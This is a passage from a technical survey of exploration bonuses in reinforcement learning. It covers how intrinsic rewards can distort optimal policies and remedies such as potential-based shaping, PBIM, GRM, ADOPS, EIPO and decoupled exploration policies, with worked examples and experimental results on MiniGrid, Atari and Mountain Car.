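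By contrast, all three bonuses lowered the average return in FourRooms, where the agent starts at a random place in one of four connected rooms and has to find a goal at another random place. The count bonus lowered the return only slightly. Wang and colleagues' agents also did worse with bonuses on this map.

The researchers recorded how much time the trained agents spent on each square. Agents without a bonus moved from room to room and favoured a direct route to the goal. Agents with the entropy bonus spent too long searching inside rooms, and those with the curiosity bonus had a less settled route than agents without a bonus. Despite the extra searching, the bonuses did not make agents visit more of the map overall.

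Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, had used nearly the same experimental design and also found that the count bonus explored best when the agent received a compact description of the grid. The count bonus did much worse when the agent received colour images, while the entropy bonus was less affected. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues note that returns on FourRooms were near 0.9 in the earlier study and about 0.6 in theirs. They suggest that the earlier agents may have trained on a single layout, which would make the goal much easier to find.

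### A guarantee that training did not reach

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also trained agents with a correction called Generalized Reward Matching, which adjusts a bonus so that it cannot change the optimal policies. If this guarantee carried over to training, agents trained with the correction should have behaved more like agents with no bonus.

To test this, they compared how often agents with and without a bonus visited each square. Their measure, policy divergence, is 0 if the two patterns are identical and 2 if they have no squares in common. A value of 0.4 means one agent would have to spend a fifth of its time on different squares to match the other.

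| Bonus | DoorKey 8×8 | Empty room | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Count, corrected | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Entropy, corrected | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Curiosity | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Curiosity, corrected | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

In 7 of the 12 comparisons, the corrected bonus moved behaviour further from the no-bonus pattern than the original bonus did. Some of this divergence may be ordinary variation, since two agents trained without a bonus would also differ, and the study does not report by how much.

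A high divergence is not necessarily bad. In the empty room, agents without a bonus sometimes took routes with an unnecessary turn, whereas agents with the entropy bonus took an almost perfect route. With the count bonus, the correction raised the number of successful runs from 4 to 6 on the larger DoorKey map but lowered it from 10 to 7 in RedBlueDoors. On the FourRooms layout that the researchers mapped in detail, agents with the corrected count bonus searched the other three rooms and rarely went near the goal.

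This is consistent with the guarantee, which concerns the best policy under the reward. The agents had not reached that policy, with or without a bonus, and the correction changed the rewards they learned from during training. Training was also fairly short. The reported settings imply about 2 million steps per run, although the paper also gives larger totals. In comparison, Kayal and colleagues had trained for 40 million steps on the larger DoorKey map.

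### The earlier evidence from Atari

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues included maps that PPO could learn without a bonus so that they could compare against normal behaviour. Earlier research had concentrated on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents without a bonus learned very little. Ali Taiga, Fedus and colleagues (2020), in *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods In The Arcade Learning Environment*, tested whether the gains from bonuses in that game extended to other Atari games.

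One study tested every bonus with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and compared the results with ε-greedy exploration. An ε-greedy agent takes a random action a small fraction of the time. Two pseudo-count bonuses and random network distillation each averaged close to 5,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, far above ε-greedy. On six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses made no visible difference overall, and on *Gravitar* ε-greedy did better.

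Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by about as much. After 50 million frames, for example, an agent with one pseudo-count bonus scored 19,228 on *Seaquest*, compared with 4,916 for an ε-greedy agent. On *Robotank*, an agent with the same bonus scored 4.6, compared with 62.2 for ε-greedy.

Ali Taiga and colleagues had followed the usual practice of tuning the coefficients on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so they considered whether they had chosen the wrong ones. Retuning two of the bonuses on five easier games improved results on those games but not on easy games in general. Training for a billion frames instead of 200 million did not generally improve results on the hard games either.

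They suggest that Rainbow had made the bonuses less necessary. Rainbow stores past experience and replays surprising events more often, so an agent can learn from a rare reward without a bonus to draw it back to the same place. This would also explain why the six hard games no longer distinguished the methods, because researchers had classed them as hard using an older, weaker algorithm.

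## Bonuses built so that they cannot change the best policy

A designer who doesn't know the distances in a task cannot calculate a safe size for a bonus. In 1999, Ng and colleagues published a form of bonus that is safe at any size, because the agent eventually pays back whatever it receives. For a step from state s to state s′, the bonus is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Adding F to the task reward does not change the set of optimal policies, in any environment and for any choice of Φ. No other form of added bonus has this property without further assumptions about the environment.

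### Why the payments cancel

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The intermediate potentials cancel, as the drives did in Metoyer's bonus, so after N steps only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, discounting shrinks the first term to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by this same amount, so the bonus does not change which policies are best.

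Klassen points out that a policy that is near-optimal for the combined return is equally close to optimal on the task. For example, if its combined return is 0.02 below the best, its task return is also 0.02 below the best. Without discounting, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reach an end state and that the potential there be zero.

### A safe bonus for the corridor

In the corridor example, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The goal is 10 steps away, or 16 if the agent goes through the subgoal, which it reaches at step 5. The discount γ is 0.99. Let Φ be 0 until the agent visits the subgoal, 0.1 after that, and 0 again when the episode ends.

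| Step | Bonus | Contribution to the return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (reaches the subgoal) | 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099 | 0.0941 |
| 6 to 15 | 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.001 each | −0.0090 in total |
| 16 (reaches the goal) | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | −0.0851 |

The contributions add up to zero. The longer trip is worth 0.851, as it was without a bonus, and the direct route is still better at 0.904. Going back to the subgoal brings no second bonus, because the potential is already 0.1. An agent that never finishes loses 0.001 per step forever, which also cancels the 0.099.

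The guarantee depends on the penalty of 0.001 for waiting, even though it is small. Suppose the designer leaves out the discount and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Reaching the subgoal then adds 0.1 to the reward, waiting adds nothing and finishing subtracts 0.1. The best route doesn't change with a potential this small. If the potential were above 1, however, finishing would subtract more than the goal's reward, and the best policy would be to visit the subgoal and never finish. Wang and colleagues note that their model-written rewards don't include the discount correction, so they claim no guarantee for them.

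It also matters that the potential drops to zero at the goal. If it stayed at 0.1 there, the last bonus would be −0.001 instead of −0.1. The agent would keep about 0.084 of its bonus, and the longer trip would be worth 0.936, more than the direct route. Marek Grześ analysed this problem in 2017. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), when episodes have finite length, the only requirement on Φ is that it be zero in all terminal states.

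### Why other forms are not always safe

A plain bonus can change the best policy. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 for entering a subgoal, and no later penalty cancels this bonus. The agent has a single choice. One action leads straight to a dead end and earns a task reward of 0.05. The other leads to the subgoal and then to the same dead end, with no task reward. The first action is best for the task, but the bonus makes the second worth more. Shrinking the bonus doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because another environment could have an even smaller task reward.

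The general proof works the same way. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives a version adapted from the original. It first constructs the only potential that could match the bonus, using the bonuses the agent would collect by going to a dead end and staying there. If the bonus is not potential-based, at least one step must have a bonus different from the one this potential implies. Let Δ be the actual bonus minus the implied one, and suppose it is positive. The proof then sets up a choice between that step and the direct route to the dead end, and gives the direct route an extra task reward of Δ/2. The bonus favours the other route by Δ, so it reverses the choice. If Δ is negative, the same construction reverses the choice in the other direction.

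In this argument, the critic chooses the environment after seeing the bonus. In a particular environment, many other bonuses also leave the best policy unchanged. Doubling the task reward, for instance, never changes which policy is best. The course notes *Reward Shaping* say that the original converse relies on an assumption about the environment's transitions, and that Jenner and colleagues proved a similar result under weaker assumptions in 2022. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

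### Potentials as initial estimates

The ideal potential is the value of each state under an optimal policy. With that potential, the best action in every state has a combined return of 0, and every other action has a negative return. In the corridor, an agent five steps from the goal that moved back a step would immediately receive −0.019, so it could recognise the mistake without waiting for the episode to end.

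A designer who knew these values would not need learning, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Ng and colleagues used a grid in which each move had an 80% chance of going in the intended direction. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to get a rough estimate of the number of steps left, and used the negative of that number as the potential. In another grid the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. Forbes and colleagues report that shaping of this kind helped an agent learn more quickly to visit a series of goals.

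Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent can get the same benefit without any bonus. Take two Q-learning agents. Agent A receives the bonus and starts with all its value estimates at zero. Agent B receives no bonus, but its estimate for every action in state s starts at Φ(s). When both agents have the same experience, A corrects its estimate Q_A(s, a) in proportion to

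r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q_A(s′, ·) − Q_A(s, a)

At the start, Q_A equals Q_B − Φ. Substituting this makes the potentials cancel and leaves

r + γ max Q_B(s′, ·) − Q_B(s, a)

which is B's correction. The two agents therefore make identical updates, and A's estimates always stay below B's by Φ(s). This gap is the same for every action in a state, so both agents rank the actions in the same order. Under a broad class of rules for choosing actions, their behaviour is indistinguishable.

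The result explains why a bad potential can slow learning but does no permanent harm. It acts as a wrong initial estimate, which experience eventually corrects. Suppose Φ in the corridor is 10 after the subgoal instead of 0.1. This is equivalent to an initial estimate of 10 for states whose true value is at most 1. An agent one step from the goal would receive 1 − 10 = −9 for finishing, or −0.1 per step for staying. Staying forever gives a discounted total of −10, so finishing is better by exactly the task reward. But an agent that counted only the next 200 steps would calculate about −8.7 for staying, so it would not finish.

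Lidayan and colleagues derive a limit on this kind of error. If an agent maximises its combined return over only k steps, its task return over those steps falls short of the best possible by at most 2γᵏ times the largest size of the potential. For k = 200, the limit is 2.7 if the largest size is 10 and 0.027 if it is 0.1.

Designers can easily set the initial estimates directly when the agent keeps them in a table, but this is much harder with a neural network, which is one reason they still use the bonus.

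### Why curiosity bonuses need an extension

A potential that depends only on the state cannot reproduce a novelty or prediction-error bonus, because these bonuses change with the agent's experience even when the state is the same.

In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved that the potential can change over time without changing the best policy, provided the bonus for moving between two states uses each state's potential at the time the agent entered it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on this result to keep improving a potential during training. Lidayan and colleagues point out that the 2012 proof does not cover tasks divided into episodes.

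Letting the potential also depend on the agent's actions, as Harutyunyan and colleagues' conversion did, is riskier. According to Forbes and colleagues, that conversion protects only the first action in an episode, and later actions may be wrong for the task.

Forbes and colleagues allow the potential to depend on anything, including the whole history of training. In an episode of N steps, the bonuses from step t onwards add up to γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t, where the subscripts now stand for times instead of states. The optimal policies stay the same if the expected value of this sum doesn't depend on what the agent does at step t. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode is one way to meet this condition.

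### Paying the bonus back at the end

Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) uses this freedom to convert an existing bonus into one that cannot change the best policy. The agent receives its usual bonuses until the last step of the episode. On that step, PBIM gives no new bonus and subtracts all the earlier ones, each divided by γ once for every step since the agent received it. *ELLA* makes the same subtraction only when the agent succeeds, whereas PBIM also makes it after a failure.

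The method works because the penalty grows at the same rate as discounting shrinks it. At any point in an episode, the present value of the penalty for past bonuses is fixed, whatever the agent does next. Any further bonus is offset by a penalty of equal present value. Stalling doesn't help the agent avoid the penalty, provided the episode eventually ends.

The bonus must not depend on the agent's later actions, because then the current debt would not be fixed. Count bonuses, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and random network distillation (RND) meet this condition. Empowerment generally does not, because it depends on what the agent could do next.

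PBIM can also mislead the agent at first. Most exploration bonuses are positive, so the agent receives many small rewards and then a large penalty at the final step. It may learn that the places it reaches late in an episode are bad, though these are often the places it most needs to explore. A normalised version subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that on average neither the early steps nor the final one is rewarded or penalised.

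### Choosing when to pay it back

Generalized Reward Matching, or GRM, lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus from the agent's reward. Each bonus must be subtracted exactly once, with the same adjustment for discounting, and never before the agent receives it. Forbes and colleagues prove that every potential-based bonus that meets their condition can be written in this form, and that every bonus in this form can be written as a potential-based bonus that meets their condition.

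One tested version cancels each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. With D = 0, each bonus is cancelled immediately and the agent receives no net bonus. If D is longer than the episode, the method is the same as PBIM. With D = 1, the agent receives the current bonus minus 1/γ times the previous one. When it enters an interesting area, the bonus rises sharply and the agent gets a positive reward. If it stays there and the bonus remains at 0.1, it gets 0.1 − 0.101 = −0.001 per step, like the corridor agent after the subgoal.

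The bonus can't increase an agent's total return, so it can only guide an agent that has not yet learned this. Forbes and colleagues favour some delay before the bonus is repaid because it makes the repayment harder to discover. If the delay is too long, though, the agent may still be misled when training ends.

The experiment compared the methods on the 8-by-8 DoorKey task, using PPO and a bonus of α/n for the nth visit to a square within an episode. The table shows the results for α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995.

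| Bonus | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | 635 |
| Count bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | never | 635 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The ordinary count bonus resets in each episode, so it kept rewarding unnecessary steps even after the agent had learned the task. All the corrected bonuses, and the task reward alone, have the same optimal policies. But two of the agents trained with these rewards never learned to reach the goal reliably in 10 million steps, while others needed little more than a million. With α = 0.02, GRM with D = 1 and no normalisation also failed. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so some of the differences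 may be due to chance.

A similar problem arose on a simpler task in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), where Q-learning agents had to walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal. They reached it without a bonus but not with RND or unnormalised PBIM. Agents with normalised PBIM did as well as those with no bonus. In the later paper's version of the task, agents with unnormalised PBIM did reach the goal, but they learned more slowly than agents with no bonus. These gains on small grids are more favourable than the mixed results Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found for reward matching on MiniGrid.

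### Long episodes and action-dependent bonuses

Repayment at the end fails in long episodes. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied PBIM to *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an episode can last 4,500 steps. At γ = 0.99, a bonus from the first step has to be divided by 0.99 about 4,500 times, so the final penalty is on the order of 10¹⁹. Penalties of this size made the agents settle on standing still almost immediately, and they never scored a point.

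GRM did best with the shortest delay but scored lower than plain RND. A method that gradually removes the bonus performed well at first, then quickly got worse as the bonus approached zero halfway through training.

The 2025 paper's alternative, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only when the bonus would reverse a decision. The agent estimates its task return and bonus return separately. Suppose its current policy has a task return of 0.50 and a bonus return of 0.10, for a total of 0.60. Opening a side door would lower the task return to 0.48 but raise the bonus return to 0.20, for a total of 0.68. ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 0.08 from the bonus, which brings the door's total just below 0.60. If the door's bonus return were only 0.11, its total would be 0.59 and ADOPS would leave the bonus alone. When an action is at least as good for the task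 as the current policy, ADOPS raises the bonus if needed to keep the action's total from being lower than the policy's.

This allows bonuses that no potential-based method can express. Forbes and colleagues give the example of a bonus equal to the task reward, which doesn't change the best policy even though its return depends on the agent's actions. GRM would remove that dependence and much of the useful information with it, whereas the ideal form of ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged. ADOPS also works when episodes never end and when bonuses depend on later actions.

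In exchange, its guarantee requires more of the learning algorithm. The proof assumes that the estimates of both returns are accurate and that training never settles on a policy that could be clearly improved by changing one action in one state. The correction may do little good before the agent has found any task reward, because the agent then has little basis for judging which actions are worse for the task.

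A variant called ADOPES therefore phases in the correction during training, so its agents spent most of their training with only part of the correction that the guarantee requires. ADOPES had the highest final score of all the methods, and its advantage over plain RND was statistically significant (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each). All versions of ADOPS beat the earlier methods that preserve the optimal policy.

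### Information and opportunity

To work out what an exploring agent should aim for, Lidayan and colleagues treat learning itself as a decision problem in which the state includes everything the agent has observed so far. The value of such a state has two parts. The value of opportunity is the expected return from the agent's current position given only its initial knowledge. The value of information is the change in that expected return due to what the agent has learned since.

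In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. Moving to or from a nearby bush gives a reward of −5. The bush has a 10% chance of having food, which would give 150 per step. With γ = 0.95, eating the weed forever is worth 420. Going to the bush and staying there even if it is empty is worth only 280, so an algorithm that ignores its own future learning would never go. But going to the bush and returning if it is empty is worth about 600.

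Most novelty, prediction-error and information-gain bonuses are meant to supply the value of information that ordinary algorithms miss. Bonuses for getting closer to a goal, reaching a subgoal or possessing the ball mainly signal opportunity. Either kind misleads the agent when it doesn't match the real value. The noisy television is an example of this for information, and an optional subgoal may be one for opportunity.

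A potential can depend on this larger state, including the agent's knowledge. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus of this form never changes which learning strategy is best. They tested this with a program that trains other agents to play two slot machines for 10 turns. One machine pays 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the agents aren't told which is which. To discourage needless switching, the researchers rewarded the program for pulls of whichever machine paid out first. When this reward was a plain bonus, the trained agents stuck with that machine even when it was the worse one. When the number of these pulls was used as a potential instead, the program found good strategies sooner and still ended with the best one.

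### Potentials that only rise

Most designers care more about getting a good final policy than about whether the agent learned it in the best possible way. For them, Lidayan and colleagues propose potentials that never fall during training and have an upper limit, such as the number of different places the agent has ever visited.

One test of the idea used 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 on every pull. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With γ = 0.9, pulling a new lever earns a bonus 0.9 higher than pulling a familiar one. The bonus on each later step is then 0.1 lower, which adds up to a discounted loss of 0.9 and cancels the gain. Once the agent has tried all the levers, every pull earns a bonus of −10, so the bonus no longer favours any of them.

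On average over 32 runs, agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents that explored only at random, and they still learned to pull the right lever every time. Agents with an entropy bonus, which rewarded variety in the last 10 pulls, kept switching between the right lever and others. Pulling ten different levers in a row earned an entropy bonus of about 23 per step (using natural logarithms), more than the 10 from the right lever.

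The proof for tasks with episodes uses the cancelling sum again. If every episode has N steps, the bonuses add up to γᴺ times the final potential, minus the starting potential. The agent can influence only the final potential. Because the potential never falls and has a ceiling, there must be a time after which it rises by less than any given amount, say 0.01. From then on, the agent's policy gains less than 0.01 from raising the potential. If that policy has the highest combined return, its task return must be within 0.01 of the best possible. The guarantee is therefore only approximate, and the proof sets no time by which it takes effect.

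Unlike PBIM, this method lets an agent keep part of its reward for a discovery when the episode ends. Lidayan and colleagues object to taking the bonus back at the end of each episode, as Forbes and colleagues do, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one. The objection is reasonable for information, but a rising potential can lead the agent to favour detours until the potential levels off, whereas PBIM's guarantee applies from the first episode.

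In the corridor, suppose Φ becomes 0.1 the first time the agent visits the subgoal and stays at 0.1 for the rest of training. The agent keeps some of the bonus in that first episode. In later episodes the potential is 0.1 on every route, so the bonus no longer gives the agent a reason to visit the subgoal. But the penalty of 0.001 per step continues and would favour shorter episodes. To prevent this, the last step of an episode that ends early must include all the remaining penalties.

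### Three bonuses for Mountain Car

Mountain Car is a standard test in which an underpowered car must first drive up the opposite slope of a valley to build enough momentum to get out. The agent receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. Lidayan and colleagues trained PPO agents 10 times with each of three bonuses based on displacement, the car's horizontal distance from the lowest point.

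The plain bonus was four times the current displacement. It got the car further from the bottom early in training, but the agents eventually learned to avoid the goal and collect more bonus, because the bonus exceeds the step penalty whenever the displacement is above 0.25. A smaller coefficient might have avoided the problem.

Using the current displacement as a potential removed this incentive, but it didn't help the agents learn. The researchers suggest that the car soon lost any bonus it gained by climbing, because it rolled down again. The car has to roll down to solve the task, so this potential penalised necessary moves.

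The best bonus used the greatest displacement the car had reached so far in training, smoothed so that a single lucky swing didn't affect it too much. This potential doesn't fall when the car rolls back. With this bonus, agents explored further and reached the goal sooner than without a bonus, and they didn't learn to avoid the goal. Both potential-based bonuses preserve the optimal policy, so a designer could not have used that guarantee to predict which one would work.

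Lidayan and colleagues also converted a curiosity bonus that had trapped an agent in front of a noisy television. Their test world was a row of eight states, with the television near the start and the reward at the far end. A Q-learning agent with a large enough prediction-error bonus stayed at the television and earned almost no task reward. The researchers replaced the bonus with two potentials. The first was the error of a fixed model on the current state, and the second was the best accuracy the agent's own model had achieved so far on a fixed set of transitions. With this version, the agent found the reward faster than with no bonus. However, the researchers had set the fixed model's errors by hand and made them largest in the half of the row that contained the reward, so the first potential also guided the agent towards the reward.

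## Limiting the bonus or confining it to a separate policy

Potential-based shaping cancels a bonus's effect on the best policy. Other remedies leave some distortion but are meant to keep it out of the final task policy. A designer can shrink the bonus during training, give it to a separate exploration policy, or use it to train skills that the agent then chooses between based on task reward.

### Fading the coefficient

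The simplest schedule lowers the bonus coefficient β linearly to zero or a small value. At zero, the agent trains on the task reward alone, so the objective avoids the lasting bias that Caron and colleagues warn about.

Reducing the bonus to zero over training can leave the agent little time to unlearn looping at the subgoal. In the corridor with the goal 10 steps away and γ = 0.99, looping is optimal while each visit earns more than about 0.019. If the bonus starts at 0.1 and falls steadily to zero, looping stays optimal for the first 81% of training, or the first 92% if the goal is 100 steps away.

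Fading the bonus faster leaves more time for this, but the bonus may run out before the agent finds the goal. Fading can also undo earlier progress, as it did in Forbes and colleagues' tests on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

A smaller constant coefficient may only make the problem rarer. When Metoyer halved the coefficient in one DoorKey setting, 3 of 10 agents still farmed the key, down from 7 of 10.

### Adjusting the weight by results

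Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, replaced the fixed schedule with a rule that responds to the agent's progress. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), starts from this objective:

maximise: task return + bonus return

subject to: task return = the highest task return that any policy can achieve

If an agent could meet the constraint exactly, the bonus would only affect its choice among policies that are equally good for the task. The corridor agent would skip the subgoal however large the bonus, because even one detour lowers the task return. In a maze with two equally short routes, an agent would take the one with the larger bonus.

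The highest achievable task return is unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return as a stand-in. The main policy, which Chen and colleagues call the mixed policy, learns from the reward

(1 + α) r_ext + r_int

where α is never negative. The bonus therefore has an effective weight of 1/(1 + α) relative to the task reward, which is 1 when α is 0 and 0.1 when α is 9. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.1 per visit, looping stops being optimal once α exceeds about 4.3. EIPO updates α as follows:

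α ← α − step size × (task return of mixed policy − task return of task policy)

If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task policy, the bonus is probably distracting the agent, so α rises. If the mixed policy earns more, exploration is helping and α falls.

To reduce the experience needed, one policy acts while the other learns from the results, and they swap roles when the objective stops improving. EIPO uses the same experience to estimate the difference between their returns. This assumes that the policies behave similarly, because otherwise one policy's experience would be a poor guide to the other's return.

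Chen and colleagues first tried EIPO in a small world with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom. Dots in the corridor moved to new random places in each episode, so they kept producing a random network distillation (RND) bonus. The dots distracted agents with a constant RND bonus, which did worse than agents with no bonus. EIPO agents did best. Their α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as they found the goal, and rose after about a million steps.

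The main test covered 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. Chen and colleagues estimated that PPO with RND had a 0.49 probability of outscoring PPO without a bonus, so the bonus hurt about as often as it helped, much as Ali Taiga and colleagues had found. EIPO had an estimated probability of 0.65 of outscoring PPO without a bonus, and 0.59 of outscoring a linearly fading RND bonus. In most games α rose during training, but in *Carnival* it fell towards the end and the score jumped, so a fading schedule would have cut exploration when it was most useful.

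These results are better evidence that EIPO avoids harm than that it improves exploration. On the games where RND beats plain PPO, EIPO's average PPO-normalised score was 436, against 427 for the best version of RND, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped almost completely. The gains were also less consistent when the researchers replaced RND with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. The researchers suggest that the starting value and step size of α may need tuning for each bonus, so EIPO may replace one setting that needs tuning with two.

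EIPO gives the bonus the same weight in every state, although an agent may know one part of its environment well and another hardly at all. In *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) train a small neural network to choose a coefficient β(s) for each state so that the weighted bonus β(s) r_int correlates with the task return that follows. A penalty keeps the coefficients close to a default value. On sparse-reward MiniGrid tasks, agents using this method learned faster and more steadily than agents with a fixed coefficient.

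Every return is zero until the agent earns some task reward, so the correlation is uninformative before then. It can also be misleading later, because states near a goal precede high returns whether or not the agent explores there. The network could therefore raise the bonus where the agent needs it least.

### Learning the bonus itself

Singh and colleagues found their reward functions by testing thousands of candidates. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, adjust the bonus while the agent learns.

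Their agent contains a policy and a bonus function, both neural networks. After each batch of experience, the algorithm changes the policy to increase the sum of task reward and bonus. It then changes the bonus function to increase the task return alone. To do this, it has to work out how a different bonus would have affected the task, which it does with the chain rule:

effect of bonus on task return = effect of policy on task return × effect of bonus on policy

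Suppose the agent picks up a key and later earns task reward. A slightly larger bonus for the pickup would have made the updated policy pick up keys more often, and the later reward suggests this would have helped, so the algorithm raises the bonus. If pickups tend to precede low task returns, it lowers the bonus, possibly below zero.

Zheng and colleagues added learned bonuses to a standard algorithm, A2C, on 15 Atari games. The average score improved on all 15, and by more than 10% on nine. But they tried up to 24 combinations of settings for the new method on each game and reported the best, while plain A2C kept its default settings. A constant bonus for staying alive did better than the learned bonus on two games, *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*.

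They also tested five simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, this time without tuning the method for each one. They made the task reward sparser by delivering it in a lump every 20 steps. Learned bonuses improved PPO's results on four robots and worsened them on the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant. On three of the five, a policy that received only the learned bonus did about as well as one that also received the task reward, so the bonus had evidently captured much of what the task required.

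Each calculation covers only the next policy update, so a bonus gets no credit for benefits that appear much later. In Singh and colleagues' experiment with boxes, this method would have had no task reward to learn from until food appeared halfway through the agent's life. The same problem arises in any task in which the agent hasn't yet succeeded. Zheng and colleagues chose Atari games on which A2C already performed well, so their results are weak evidence about tasks with very rare rewards.

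A search that judges each bonus by a whole training run can detect delayed benefits, but it takes far more computation. Metoyer used 1,440 training runs to test 240 simple reward functions and another 120 to compare the finalists. The search also could not reject functions for weaknesses that its tasks did not expose, as the failures with the reset action showed. Metoyer recommends selecting reward functions on a set of tasks that vary in structure and include any exploits the designer can anticipate.

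### Exploring with one policy and learning the task with another

Changing the bonus's weight still leaves the bonus in the reward of the policy that has to do the task. A designer can avoid this by training two policies on the same stored experience. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version called DEEP, in which the exploration policy learns from the exploration bonus and the task policy learns from the task reward. The task policy is then always the agent's best current estimate of how to do the task, whereas a policy trained on the sum of the two rewards stays biased until the bonus reaches zero.

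*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) trains the exploring policy on the sum of both rewards, and again trains the task policy on task reward alone. It aims to make results less sensitive to the bonus settings. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) trains several exploring policies, each with its own bonus. It calculates how changes to each policy would affect the task return, and uses the results to update a base policy whose only objective is the task reward.

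In the two designs from 2021, the task policy must learn off-policy, meaning from actions that another policy chose. Q-learning can do this, but standard PPO is designed to learn from its own recent actions. Off-policy learning becomes less reliable as the two policies diverge.

Separation keeps the bonus out of the task policy's objective, but the bonus still affects the experience that policy learns from. If the exploring policy in the corridor loops at the subgoal and never reaches the goal, the shared experience contains no task reward for the task policy to learn from. Keeping the policies similar can also fail. Chen and colleagues tested a version of the decoupled method that penalised the exploring policy for differing from the task policy. On the games where RND beats plain PPO, it scored 1.54, compared with 385 for ordinary RND on the same scale. The penalty may have held the exploring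 policy close to a task policy that had found very little.

### Calling an explorer as an action

Explore Options, which Bagot, Mets and Latré introduced in 2020 for small tasks, let the task policy decide when to explore. The agent has one Exploiter, which receives only the task reward, and one or more Explorers, which each receive only their own bonus. The Exploiter has an extra action for each Explorer. When it chooses one, that Explorer takes control for a fixed number of steps, and the Exploiter receives any task reward earned during those steps.

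A bonus can therefore attract an Explorer without making it worthwhile for the Exploiter to call that Explorer. Suppose an Explorer earns a bonus by watching a noisy television, and the Exploiter can already reach a goal. With γ = 0.99, a 50-step call delays the goal and cuts its discounted value by about 40%, so the Exploiter should learn not to make the call.

*Deep Learning of Intrinsically Motivated Options in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Bagot, Mets and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to neural networks. In a four-room grid, the Exploiter soon learned to call the Explorer when the agent was far from the goal. The agent did better than one trained on a weighted sum of the rewards.

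On 11 Atari games, the researchers used one Explorer with an RND bonus and another with a constant penalty of 0.025 per step, which drives it away from familiar places. Scores were broadly similar to those of agents trained on a weighted sum. The separation was clearest in *Pitfall!*, where both Explorers were drawn to interactions that lost points. The Exploiter ignored those interactions and learned to stand still, scoring zero, which avoided losing points but did not solve the game.

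Bagot and colleagues then added an Explorer whose bonus was a random number. This addition did no visible harm on the three games they used for tuning. Setting the length of a call to 15, 50 or 200 steps also made little difference.

The method did worse than the same algorithm without a bonus on *Gravitar*, and worse than a weighted sum with RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Explorers control the agent only a small share of the time, so they learn mostly from other policies' experience. Bagot and colleagues note that the Explorers were weaker than agents in the original RND study. The Exploiter also can't learn which Explorers are useful until it has found some task reward. To keep exploration going, the researchers forced some calls to the Explorers during training. When they switched these forced calls off for evaluation, scores rose on every game except *Solaris*.

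### Paying one level for subgoals

*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) describes h-DQN, an agent with a meta-controller that chooses a subgoal and a controller that tries to reach it. The controller receives a reward of 1 for reaching the chosen subgoal and 0 otherwise. The meta-controller receives the task reward that arrives while the controller is working. Once the controller succeeds, the meta-controller chooses again, so the controller can keep collecting reward from the same subgoal only if the meta-controller keeps selecting it.

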